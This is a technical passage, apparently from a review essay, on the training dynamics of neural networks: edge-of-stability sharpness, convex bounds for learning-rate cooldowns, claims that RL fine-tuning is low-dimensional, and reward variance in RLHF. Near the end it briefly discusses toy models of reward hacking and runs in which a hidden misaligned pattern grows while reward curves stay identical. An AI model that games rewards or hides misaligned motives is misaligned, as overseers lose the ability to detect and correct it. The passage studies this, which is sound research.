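The distance from the minimum shrinks if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so η must be less than 2/S. With a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature must therefore be below 20. If the curvature is 5, each step halves the distance. If it is 15, each step takes the ball past the minimum to the other side, but still halves the distance. If it is 21, each step flips the sign of x and multiplies the distance by 1.1, so after 50 steps the ball is about 117 times as far away as when it started.

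With many variables, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, therefore limits the learning rate for every direction, and progress along flat directions is slow. At a learning rate of 0.1, a direction with curvature 0.01 takes 693 steps to halve its error. If the curvature is negative, 1 − ηS is above 1 at any learning rate, which is how gradient descent escapes from a saddle.

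Adam has a different limit because it uses momentum and divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. What matters is the sharpness of the surface after the same rescaling. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the limit is

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

where β₁ sets how long the momentum lasts. At the common value of 0.9, the second factor is 19, which may help explain why Adam tolerates such a wide range of learning rates.

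### Training at the limit

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that training can succeed without the sharpness staying below 2/η, contrary to the natural assumption. In full-batch training, where every step uses the whole dataset, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, a process they called progressive sharpening, and then hovered there. The loss fluctuated over short stretches but kept falling over longer ones. They named this regime the edge of stability. When they lowered the learning rate, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new, higher limit.

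*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image transformer trained at a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness reaches 200 at around step 2,900 and stays close to it. The quadratic model correctly predicts the threshold of 200, which is 2 divided by the learning rate, but wrongly predicts that training will diverge once the sharpness exceeds it.

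Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, traced the error to the third-order term of the loss, which a quadratic leaves out. A surface with two variables shows how it works:

$$L(x,s) = \tfrac12 s x^2 - \alpha s$$

This is a trough that runs along s. Its floor slopes downwards, and its walls steepen along the way because the curvature across the trough is s itself. Gradient descent gives

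$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta s_t)\,x_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac12 x_t^2\right)$$

While x is small, the ball slides along the floor and s rises. Once s passes 2/η, the ball bounces from wall to wall in growing jumps. The x² term is the same on both walls, so the effects of the bounces add up and push s back down. Once s falls below 2/η, the bounces shrink and the cycle restarts.

Suppose η is 0.1, α is 0.02, and the ball reaches s = 20 with x at 0.002. The sharpness s climbs to about 20.4 over roughly 200 steps. The bounces then grow to about 0.7, which temporarily raises the loss by almost 5 and drives the sharpness down to about 19.6. With very small steps, the ball would slide along the floor and the sharpness would rise indefinitely.

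A network has many other directions, and the loss keeps falling along them during this cycle. Damian and colleagues show that training approximately minimizes the loss subject to the constraint that the sharpness stays at or below 2/η. Their analysis assumes that only one direction is at the limit and that something keeps pushing the sharpness up. The trough is designed to include that push. In networks, the rise in sharpness is called progressive sharpening, and Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper still describes it as theoretically unexplained.

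Other small models behave similarly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, built a simple function on which gradient descent ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* (2022) adds a nonlinear term of adjustable strength to a quadratic. Without the term, training converges only if the curvature is below 2/η. With a term of intermediate strength, the curvature tends to end up near 2/η. Premise 1 requires this kind of check, which shows that the behaviour disappears when the mechanism is removed.

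### Averaging out the bounces

Cohen and colleagues turned this account into numerical predictions for whole networks. They describe the smoothed path of training, which they call a central flow. In the trough, this means replacing x² with its average. The sharpness can stay at 20 only if that average is 2α, or 0.04, so we can find the strength of the bouncing without calculating each bounce.

In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, central flows accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical architectures, both for gradient descent and for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. The measured loss is the loss along the flow, which falls steadily, plus a contribution from the optimizer's bouncing. The derivations are informal and cover only full-batch training, and they leave a version for random batches as an open problem.

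The small-step pictures from earlier sections are accurate only at low learning rates. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small image classifiers with various optimizers at rates from about 10⁻⁷ to 1. At low rates, all the optimizers followed nearly the same small-step path once the rates were put on a common scale, but the loss had barely fallen after 200,000 steps. The edge of stability, where the choice of optimizer matters, appeared only at high rates.

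### Language models at two edges

The largest system in which researchers have measured these effects has 7 billion parameters. Kalra and colleagues searched for the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss, and defined "critical sharpness" as 2 divided by that rate. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, critical sharpness fell early in pretraining and then rose for the rest of it. The learning rate was falling during that rise, so the stability limit was rising too. These measurements show progressive sharpening at 7 billion parameters, but not that the model was at the edge of stability. Their evidence for the edge of stability comes from GPT-style models they trained themselves.

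They also used the measure to plan fine-tuning. For OLMo-2 7B, they calculated how large a step on a mixture of mathematics and web text could be before it raised the loss on any of several tasks. A mixture with about 70% web text allowed the largest such step. When they trained on different mixtures, about 60% web text gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the quadratic model on language models in realistic training, with AdamW and random batches. The models had 43 million to 787 million parameters, though most runs used the smallest size. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. At a checkpoint, they replaced the loss of each following batch with its quadratic approximation, froze Adam's rescaling, and ran the optimizer on these approximations.

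The quadratic version diverged at every learning rate, while real training remained stable. Negative curvature, which persisted throughout pretraining, caused the divergence. Suppose plain gradient descent is at its stability limit, where η times the largest curvature is 2, and the most negative curvature is 5% as large in magnitude as the largest curvature. The distance along the negatively curved direction then grows by 10% per step, or 117-fold in 50 steps. Halving the learning rate slows this growth but does not stop it. A quadratic falls forever along a direction of negative curvature, but a language model's loss cannot fall below zero, so the real surface must eventually level off or turn upwards.

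Cai and colleagues call this the edge of convexity because the surface is almost convex. After the first phase of training, the most negative curvature was at most about a tenth the size of the largest positive curvature. When they looked for the direction of most negative curvature in ten separate batches, the ten directions they found were nearly perpendicular to each other, so an estimate from one batch mostly reflects that batch. They therefore drew a fresh batch at every step of the curvature calculation.

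Meterez and colleagues report much larger negative curvature in a model with 150 million parameters. After Adam's rescaling, the negative curvature was as large as the positive curvature at a batch size of 64 sequences and larger still at 1,024. They suspect the cause is neurons that almost never activate, because Adam divides by a number close to zero for those neurons. Cai and colleagues had removed text with rare tokens, which cause a similar distortion, so their figure of a tenth may partly depend on that choice.

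To study the learning rate separately, Cai and colleagues added a penalty on distance from the checkpoint, just strong enough to cancel the negative curvature. In one example, the corrected quadratic stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. The model was therefore training at the edge of stability, and this was common across their runs, with three kinds of exception:

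- **Low learning rates.** Training often left the edge when the rate fell late in a run. It could return after a moderate cut, but not during the rest of the run after a large one.
- **Small batches.** The edge was present for much of training with 512 or 1,024 sequences per batch, and for less of it with 256. With small enough batches, the quadratic stayed stable at every rate they tried after the early phase. The batch size at which the edge appeared varied across five datasets, and was generally larger for datasets on which large batches still trained well.
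- **Very high learning rates.** At a peak rate of 0.04, the quadratic's limit was only about a tenth of the rate in use. Training continued, but the final loss was worse.

### Do small batches remove the edge?

In July 2026, Meterez and colleagues disputed the second exception. They objected that Cai and colleagues' simulations lasted at most 50 steps (50 on the smallest model and 25 on the larger ones), which covers very little text when batches are small. Meterez and colleagues ran theirs for up to 10% of the training budget and varied the batch size as well as the learning rate. They found that training was within a factor of two of a stability limit at every batch size. With 1,024 sequences per batch, this limit depended only on the learning rate. With 1 or 64 sequences, it depended on the learning rate divided by the batch size, because the instability came from noise.

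An example from their paper shows how noise can do this. Suppose the data consist of two examples, with losses ½θ² and ³⁄₂θ², and each step uses one of them at random with a learning rate of 1. Each step then multiplies the error by either 0 or −2. After ten steps, the error is zero in 1,023 runs out of 1,024 and has grown 1,024-fold in the remaining one. Almost every run converges, yet the average squared error doubles at each step. Cai and colleagues define stability by the average squared error, and Meterez and colleagues saw signs that language models can be stable in a typical run but unstable by that measure.

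I find the longer simulations more convincing on this point, although they cover one model size and required removing the 1% of sequences that caused the most extreme steps.

The same paper gives the best evidence for quadratic models. Meterez and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every tenth of training and continued training from each one on a quadratic approximation. They then measured how long the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10%, as a share of the training budget. From the halfway checkpoint, it did so for between 0% and 1.9% of the budget, depending on the batch size. From the 90% checkpoint, it did so for between 8.4% of the budget and the full 10% that they tested.

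Those figures come from runs in which the learning rate fell over time. When it stayed constant, even quadratics taken late in training predicted the loss very poorly. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the edge of stability is responsible, which fits Cai and colleagues' finding that training often leaves that edge as the learning rate falls. The successful quadratic also kept only the part of the Hessian that cannot have negative eigenvalues, so it was not the true second-order approximation of the loss. Like Cai and colleagues' penalty, this restriction removed the edge of convexity before the test began.

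### Muon separates what the bowl combines

When ηS is 2 on a quadratic with one variable, each step exactly reverses the one before, and neither the loss nor the distance from the minimum changes. A developer who relies on this model could treat any one of these three effects as a sign of the others.

Under Muon, which keeps the directions of each weight matrix's gradient but gives them all equal strength, a step can leave the loss unchanged without the next step reversing it. Suppose the weights form a diagonal matrix with entries x and y, and the loss is ½(x² + 3y²). Without momentum, Muon moves each entry by exactly the learning rate η. If η is 0.1, a step from (0.05, 0.05) leads to (−0.05, −0.05), where the loss is the same, and the next step leads straight back. A step from (0.15, 0.017) leads to (0.05, −0.083), where the loss is also nearly unchanged, but the next step is at right angles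 to the first.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, looked for these signs in language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. A version of sharpness suited to Muon still rose to about 2/η, but in the 130-million-parameter model, steps stopped reducing the loss on average before the sharpness reached that value. Successive steps were far from reversing each other at both 130 million and 1 billion parameters, although larger batches brought them closer to doing so. In the two smaller models, raising the learning rate partway through training could increase the loss at first and still lead to a lower final loss. A rise in loss just after such a change is therefore poor evidence that the new rate is too high.

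### A convex bound that predicts loss curves

Developers usually change the learning rate during a run. A popular schedule keeps it constant for most of training, then reduces it to zero in a "cooldown". The loss drops suddenly once the cooldown begins. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) shows the same drop in a bound from convex optimization. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface.

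In this bound, the learning rate at step t is γη_t, where γ is the base rate and η_t describes the schedule. D is the distance from the start to a comparison point x⋆, such as the nearest minimum, and G_t is a limit on the typical size of the gradient. Write A_k for the sum of η_t from step k to the last step, T, and B_k for the sum of η_t²G_t² over the same steps. After T steps, the expected excess loss is at most

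$$\frac{D^2}{2\gamma A_1} \;+\; \frac{\gamma B_1}{2A_1} \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{k<T}\frac{\eta_k B_k}{A_k A_{k+1}}$$

The first term is the error from not having travelled far enough, and higher learning rates reduce it. The second is the error from taking large steps. The third arises because the bound applies to the last iterate, the weights that training ends with. It depends on the size of each step relative to the steps that remain. If the rate is constant, this term grows with the logarithm of T, but a cooldown removes that growth.

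Suppose that D and every G_t are 1, that training lasts 100,000 steps with a cooldown over the last 20,000, and that γ has its best value. The bound falls from 0.0176 at step 40,000 to 0.0143 at step 80,000, then more than halves during the cooldown, ending at 0.0068.

Many textbook results bound the loss at the best point visited, or at the average of all the points. Schaipp and colleagues tried such a bound and found that it did not resemble real loss curves. The function |x| shows why the last iterate matters. Its slope is always 1 or −1, so with a constant step of 0.1 the iterate can alternate between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, with a loss of 0.05. The loss goes to zero only if the step size does. This happens because the gradients do not shrink near the minimum, and the last-iterate bound likewise shows a clear sudden drop only if the G_t stay constant.

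The bound also predicts that the best base rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as runs get longer, and that it is about twice as high for the cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training. Both predictions match earlier experiments. Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to set learning rates for Llama-style models with 124 million and 210 million parameters. Their rates for extending a finished run gave noticeably better results than continuing at the old rate. They also carried the best rate over from one schedule to another, much as μP carries it from narrow networks to wide ones.

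None of the assumptions behind the bound holds exactly. The bound covers plain stochastic gradient descent, but the models were trained with AdamW, and the negative curvature that Cai and colleagues found rules out convexity. The comparison also sets D and the G_t to 1, so it tests the shape of the loss curve, not its height. An upper bound could also match the curve's shape by accident, because the true loss may lie far below it. Schaipp and colleagues therefore calculated how badly training can actually do on a convex function, and the worst cases showed the same drop.

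### The river valley

In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed a different explanation of the drop. They picture the loss surface as a steep valley with a river that slopes gently along the bottom. A high learning rate carries the model quickly downstream but makes it bounce between the valley walls. The cooldown lets it settle onto the river, and the loss falls suddenly because the bouncing had been hiding the model's progress. In Schaipp and colleagues' summary of the proposal, the valley arises because some tokens are more random than others.

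A small calculation shows how well this can work. Let the curvature across the valley be 10 and the downstream slope 0.01, and add random noise with variance 1 to the gradient across the valley:

| Learning rate | Loss from bouncing | Progress downstream in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

After 10,000 steps at the higher rate, switching to the lower one reduces the loss by about 0.047 within roughly 20 steps. Training at the lower rate from the start would have made only a tenth as much progress downstream.

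Schaipp and colleagues suggest that the convex bound may be a much simpler explanation, since it doesn't require a river. The two explanations are compatible, because the straight valley in this calculation is a convex function and the bound applies to it. We should expect the loss to drop whether or not a real surface has a river, so we can't infer from the drop whether it has one.

Measurements of curvature are more informative. In Kalra and colleagues' GPT-style runs, the sharpness stayed at its limit while the learning rate was constant and rose when the rate fell. The straight valley has a fixed curvature and the convex bound contains no curvature, so neither predicts this rise. The trough with steepening walls does, because a lower learning rate raises the limit that had kept the sharpness from rising. The bouncing in the trough comes from instability and needs no noise. A realistic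 account of the cooldown probably needs both instability and noise as sources of bouncing, in proportions that depend on the batch size.

### From a matching curve to a mechanism

Simon and colleagues count the edge of stability, like scaling laws, as a simple empirical law comparable to Kepler's or Boyle's. Such laws can be useful before anyone can explain them. Schaipp and colleagues' experiments support using the convex bound to choose learning rates for models and schedules like theirs, even though the bound's central assumption is false. Premise 2 of the earlier argument fails, but the conclusion still holds in the cases they tested.

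That success is weak evidence about mechanism. If a river valley, a V-shaped function and a worst-case convex function all produce the same drop, seeing it in a language model hardly changes the odds between them. The drop is even weaker evidence for other consequences of convexity. On a convex surface, every minimum is global and the loss is constant along the straight line between any two minima, but the line between two independently trained language models usually crosses a high loss barrier.

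Without knowing the mechanism, we also can't predict which changes to training will end the match. When Muon replaced gradient descent, one sign of the edge still appeared but no longer occurred together with two others, and no one could have predicted this from the 2/η rule alone. Reinforcement learning is a larger change. The convex bound assumes that each step draws its data from the same distribution, but in RLHF the data change with the policy. A schedule that works in pretraining may still work in RLHF, but researchers would have to test it separately.

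## Does fine-tuning by reinforcement learning happen in few dimensions?

Toy models with two or three variables would be easier to defend if reinforcement learning changed a large model along only two or three directions, because a drawing could then show everything that moves. Several recent papers describe fine-tuning by reinforcement learning as low-dimensional. To support a toy model, they would have to show both that the weights move in few directions and that those directions correspond to the toy model's variables, such as the probability of a hack.

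The word "low-dimensional" covers four different findings:

| What is small | What researchers count |
|---|---|
| The path | Directions in weight space that a training run explores |
| The rank of the change | Independent patterns in the difference between final and initial weights |
| The trainable parameters | Numbers that training is free to adjust |
| The change in behaviour | Ways in which the model's outputs differ afterwards |

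One of these can be small while another is large. Suppose training adds t times the identity matrix to a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, and t grows steadily. The path is a straight line, but the change has rank 4,096. A rank-1 change to the same matrix takes 8,191 numbers to specify, so a run whose change always has rank 1 can still move through thousands of dimensions. A single trainable number that scales all the scores in the final layer can alter the probability of every token.

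### The path, and what a random walk looks like

*Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral's first reasoning model, reports that reinforcement learning moves weights in a low-dimensional space. Mistral's researchers applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the checkpoints from a run on a 24-billion-parameter model. They then moved the final model's weights along the top two directions and, at each new point, had the model write 16 answers to each of 512 prompts.

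They found a "length" direction along which answers became longer and earned more reward, until limited by a length penalty and the maximum length. Without the penalty, reward rose with the logarithm of length, so going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens increased reward about as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000.

This experiment is better evidence than a plot of the path, because it changes the weights and measures the effect. But the first component of a run often points roughly from its start to its end, and anything that changes steadily during training will vary along it. If answers grew longer throughout the run, "training progress" would be as accurate a label for the direction as "length". The analysis also does not report how much of the movement the two components account for.

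Even a large figure would prove little. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a walk that takes an independent random step each time, in a space with far more dimensions than steps. Each step is nearly perpendicular to all the others, so 1,000 steps explore about 1,000 dimensions. Yet for long walks the share of the variance on the k-th component is

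$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

Positions close together in time share most of their steps, so slow movements are much larger than fast ones. The k-th component follows a cosine wave with k/2 cycles over the whole walk, and its share of the variance is 6/π² times 1/k², where the factor 6/π² makes the shares add up to 1. The first component therefore gets 61% of the variance, and the first two get 76%. On the first component, the walk moves smoothly from one side to the other, which looks like movement in a consistent direction.

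Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared a random walk with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. The variances along the principal components of its training path generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, especially late in training. A slight drift in one direction is enough to produce this difference. If each of 1,000 steps combines a random part of length 1 with a constant part of length 0.1, at least 83% of the variance lies along one component, although the constant part accounts for only about 1% of each step's squared length.

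### Does gradient descent happen in a tiny subspace?

A related dispute concerns the gradient. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, trained small image classifiers and found that the gradient soon lay almost entirely within the directions of highest curvature, about one for each class. When they relabelled handwritten digits as odd or even, only two large curvatures remained. The space these directions span changed little over long stretches of training.

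They reasoned that a step using only this part of the gradient should reduce the loss almost as much as a full step, but left the test for later. Song and colleagues ran it in 2024, and *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports the same outcome. The training loss stopped falling when each update kept only its component in the steep directions, but fell as in ordinary training when that component was removed.

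The river valley from the discussion of learning rates shows how both findings can be true. At the higher learning rate in that example, the slope across the valley is typically about 1 because of the bouncing, while the slope downstream is 0.01. The slope across the valley therefore accounts for 99.99% of the average squared gradient. But the steps across the valley cancel out, while the tiny downstream steps add up, so the direction of the gradient at a typical moment is a poor guide to where training is going.

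Gur-Ari and colleagues also had a toy model, a two-class classifier whose examples sit at two points. It reproduced the concentration of the gradient that they had seen in networks. In that toy, however, the loss is exactly flat outside the steep directions, so there is no river. Restricting updates to the steep directions would change nothing, and training would carry on. The toy matched the observations it was built to explain and gave the wrong answer about the first intervention. (Its authors had presented it as an illustration, not a definitive explanation.)

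*BSFA* (2025) rescaled the steep part of the update separately from the rest, and found that the steep part mainly affects stability while the rest mainly affects speed. Leaving out the steep part from the start of training often works, but training frequently diverges at higher learning rates. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives conditions on the step size under which each part lowers the expected loss. In the river valley, for example, cutting the learning rate makes the steep part useful again until the bouncing has settled. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds the same division when several machines train separately and periodically average their weights.

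Training does not need every direction, even though the steep directions alone are not enough. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chose directions by how strongly a small change to the initial weights affects the final weights. Training restricted to several hundred to a thousand of those directions worked about as well as usual.

### One direction per matrix

Other papers study the rank of the change. For each weight matrix, subtracting the initial weights from the final ones gives a matrix ΔW, which singular value decomposition writes as a sum of rank-1 terms in order of size:

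$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) scales the first term up to the size of the whole change and tests it alone. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), a model built this way reasons almost as well as the fully trained one.

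The scaling limits what we can conclude. Suppose ΔW has one singular value of 3 and 91 of 1. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 10, and the first term holds 9% of the squared size. Scaling that term up to 10 moves the model more than three times as far along it as training did. If this raised scores, it would show that moving in that direction can be enough to raise them, even though 91% of the squared size of the actual change lay in other directions. A large model also has hundreds of weight matrices, each with its own first term.

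In *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured σ₁ as a share of the sum of all the singular values. This share grew early in training, and it grew more with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. Some of that difference follows from LoRA's cap on rank. With a cap of 32, the share can't fall below 1/32, while for an unrestricted 4,096 × 4,096 matrix it could be as low as 1/4,096.

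The same researchers also tried to forecast the path, which is harder than describing it afterwards. Once a run has ended, its outcome can always be described by how far the model has moved along the line from its initial to its final weights. But that line is unknown until training ends. The researchers fitted straight-line trends to the first ten checkpoints and used them to predict the rank-1 terms at the next five. For more than half of the updates, the forecast was worse than a constant equal to the average of the true values. A nonlinear predictor did better, and using it to skip part of training cut computation by about 37.5% without reducing performance. This is useful evidence that the path is regular, but the predictor has to learn each run's directions from its early checkpoints.

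### Thirteen trainable numbers

The most striking result concerns how few numbers training needs to adjust. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, restrict the change to each weight matrix W to

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

where U, Σ and V come from the largest singular directions of W itself, and the P_i are small random matrices fixed before training. Only the numbers v_i change, and different layers can share them. With 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning brought a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers.

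The size of the gain is less clear, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88% in another. Averages over six mathematics benchmarks are more informative. On average, training 13 numbers gave 66% of the improvement from training all the weights, and training 196 gave 87%. For a Qwen model already specialized in mathematics, training 196 numbers gave only 29%. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. The required number therefore depends on the model and the task as well as the training method.

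Because the P_i are random, this result is evidence that success does not depend on a few special directions. A random line in a room almost never touches a given wire, but it almost always crosses the plane of a given wall. If the good models formed a flat set in a space of N dimensions, 13 random directions would normally reach it only if the set had at least N − 13 dimensions. Success with so few numbers suggests that good solutions are plentiful and that many other choices of 13 directions would have worked. This argument applies only within the space that U and V allow, because the directions are random only there. Ordinary training can adjust every weight, so it need not use any such set of directions.

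A small count does have one firm consequence. If b bits specify the update and there are m independent training problems, a textbook bound says that with probability 1 − δ,

$$\text{error on new problems} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 208 bits, 7,500 problems and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.10. For 7.6 billion freely chosen 16-bit weights, it exceeds 2,000, so the bound is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the 13-parameter paper's method to obtain related bounds. These bounds apply whether or not the trained numbers mean anything, but only to new problems similar to the training problems.

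### Small changes in behaviour

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs, and that training changes its style, perhaps by making answers longer. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed version of this idea. The researchers gave an original model and its reinforcement-learned version the same partial answers, and compared the token each would choose next. In four pairs of models, the choice differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. The original model was uncertain at most of these positions, and the new choice was typically the token it had rated second most likely.

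When the trained model's choice replaced the original model's at just these positions, the original model matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. It had to, because both models always pick their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement as the answer unfolds reproduces the trained model's answer word for word. In a more informative second experiment, using the trained model's choice wherever the original model's uncertainty passed a threshold recovered all or much of the gain.

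Reinforcement learning can change a model in complex ways even though it alters few token choices per answer. An answer of 1,000 tokens would contain roughly 10 to 40 changed choices, and the right choice depends on the problem. Akgül and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter to imitate each reinforcement-learned model on 100 problems. The adapter matched that model's accuracy on two mathematics tests with at most 0.5% of the original model's parameters. Even 0.27% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 19 million numbers, though Akgül and colleagues call the change low-dimensional.

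Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with checkable answers, so it may not apply to RLHF. The closest result on human preferences comes from *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), which found that four components of one layer's activations reproduced almost all the effect of preference tuning. The study covered only one pair of 1-billion-parameter models and 80 pairs of responses, and it examined activations rather than weights.

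### From directions to a toy's variables

Geodesic's two runs with hidden motivations have identical reward curves, and they show how little we can learn from the fact that a training path is one-dimensional. In the run where the aligned pattern starts far ahead of the misaligned one, by the time the failing pattern is down to 1%, the aligned logit has risen by 3.0, the failing logit has fallen by 3.0, and the misaligned logit has risen by only 0.05. PCA would put more than 99.9% of the variance on one component. In the other run, the path is just as straight, but the misaligned logit rises instead. Someone who named the components by their effect on reward would call both the "success direction".

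Conversely, a toy landscape could accurately describe the training of a model whose weights move in millions of directions. The toy's variables are probabilities of behaviours, and each probability depends on many weights, much as the temperature of a gas depends on all its molecules. Weight movement in few directions is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the toy to apply.

To connect a direction to a toy's variable, researchers would have to find the direction from early checkpoints, before they know how the run ends. Moving the model along it should change that variable, such as how often the model hacks, without changing everything else that training affects. Removing the direction from each update, as Song and colleagues did with the steep directions, should stop the variable from changing. The variable's rate of change should also follow the toy's equation, here probability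 times advantage, even when two runs reach the same probability with different weights. Mistral's experiment did part of this for length, by moving a model along a direction and measuring the effect. Barzdukas and colleagues' Alice and Bob models would suit the remaining tests, because an experimenter can measure Alice's share of the answers at every checkpoint.

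## Reward variance and KL regularization: two RLHF results tested on language models

How far training moves a policy depends on the reward as well as on the weights. In RLHF, Razin and colleagues showed that a policy can learn very slowly even from a reward model that ranks every output correctly. They derived this partly from a toy model and tested it on language models. A second toy model, in which one bell curve has to fit a distribution with two peaks, is less well supported. People use it to explain why reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied, but it assumes a limit on the policy that language models may not have.

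### A perfect ranking and a flat landscape

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly. The gradient also depends on how far apart the scores are. Reward variance measures this spread by taking the variance of the scores over the policy's current outputs.

Suppose a policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, and their true worth is 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 1, which ranks them perfectly. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.5, which ranks one of the three pairs wrong. The reward variance is 0.001 for the accurate model and 0.24 for the flawed one, because the accurate model gives nearly the same score to the two answers the policy usually gives. With the softmax gradient from the three-action model, the average true worth at first rises almost 100 times as fast under the flawed model.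 Only the accurate model eventually leads to the best answer, but this takes a very long time.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of the slow half of this example. For the average reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount, training needs at least the time

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot|x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]\Big)^{1/3}}$$

where π_θ(0) is the initial policy. The factor c depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum output length and how strongly the network's logits respond to its parameters. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. Earlier work had shown that the gradient shrinks with the variance. The new step in the proof is that higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient cannot quickly grow back.

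This theorem covers any differentiable network that produces tokens one at a time through a softmax, so unlike the three-action model, it allows outputs to share parameters. It guarantees that learning is slow when reward variance is low. But it gives only a lower limit on learning time, so learning can still be slow when variance is high.

Two further theorems compare reward models, but they apply only when the policy is a table with a separate logit for every output. In the first, training from any initial policy is arbitrarily slow with some perfectly accurate reward model and much faster with some almost completely inaccurate one. In the second, which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy. Proving either theorem requires showing that some training run is fast, which means following its whole path, and nobody knows how to do that for a general network.

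### From the table of logits to language models

To test the comparison, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using six reward models. A separate high-quality reward model served as the ground truth in place of human preferences. They trained five of the reward models on different mixtures of data and made the sixth by moving the ground-truth scores closer together without changing their order.

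The sixth model had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. The other five had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. The ground-truth reward still rose significantly more slowly under the perfectly accurate model than under less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy worked better than training on the ground truth itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

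After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from very few reward models, including one built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy should not be taken as typical. The experiment tests the direction of the effect but not the cube-root scaling, since the theorem's minimum time rises by a factor of only 1.8 as variance falls from 0.63 to 0.11.

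Another experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama models. The reward model that produced the largest gain in ground-truth reward varied by policy, as the third theorem suggests. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the ground-truth reward to rise as much. The largest reward model had 8 billion parameters and the largest policy about 3 billion, so the evidence about how policies learn doesn't cover larger policies.

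Razin and colleagues name two simplifications, a table of logits and exact gradients. Their first theorem doesn't assume the table, and their experiments use neither, which makes the work a good example of how to support an inference from a toy problem. Newer training methods may still need a separate check. GRPO, a common method, compares each output with others for the same prompt and divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges small differences. The theorem describes the gradient without that division, although the researchers ran some of their comparisons with GRPO.

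### One bell curve and two bumps

The other result concerns the KL divergence, whose value depends on the order of its two distributions. For a target p and a model q, the forward divergence KL(p‖q) averages log(p/q) over samples from the target, while the reverse divergence KL(q‖p) averages log(q/p) over samples from the model.

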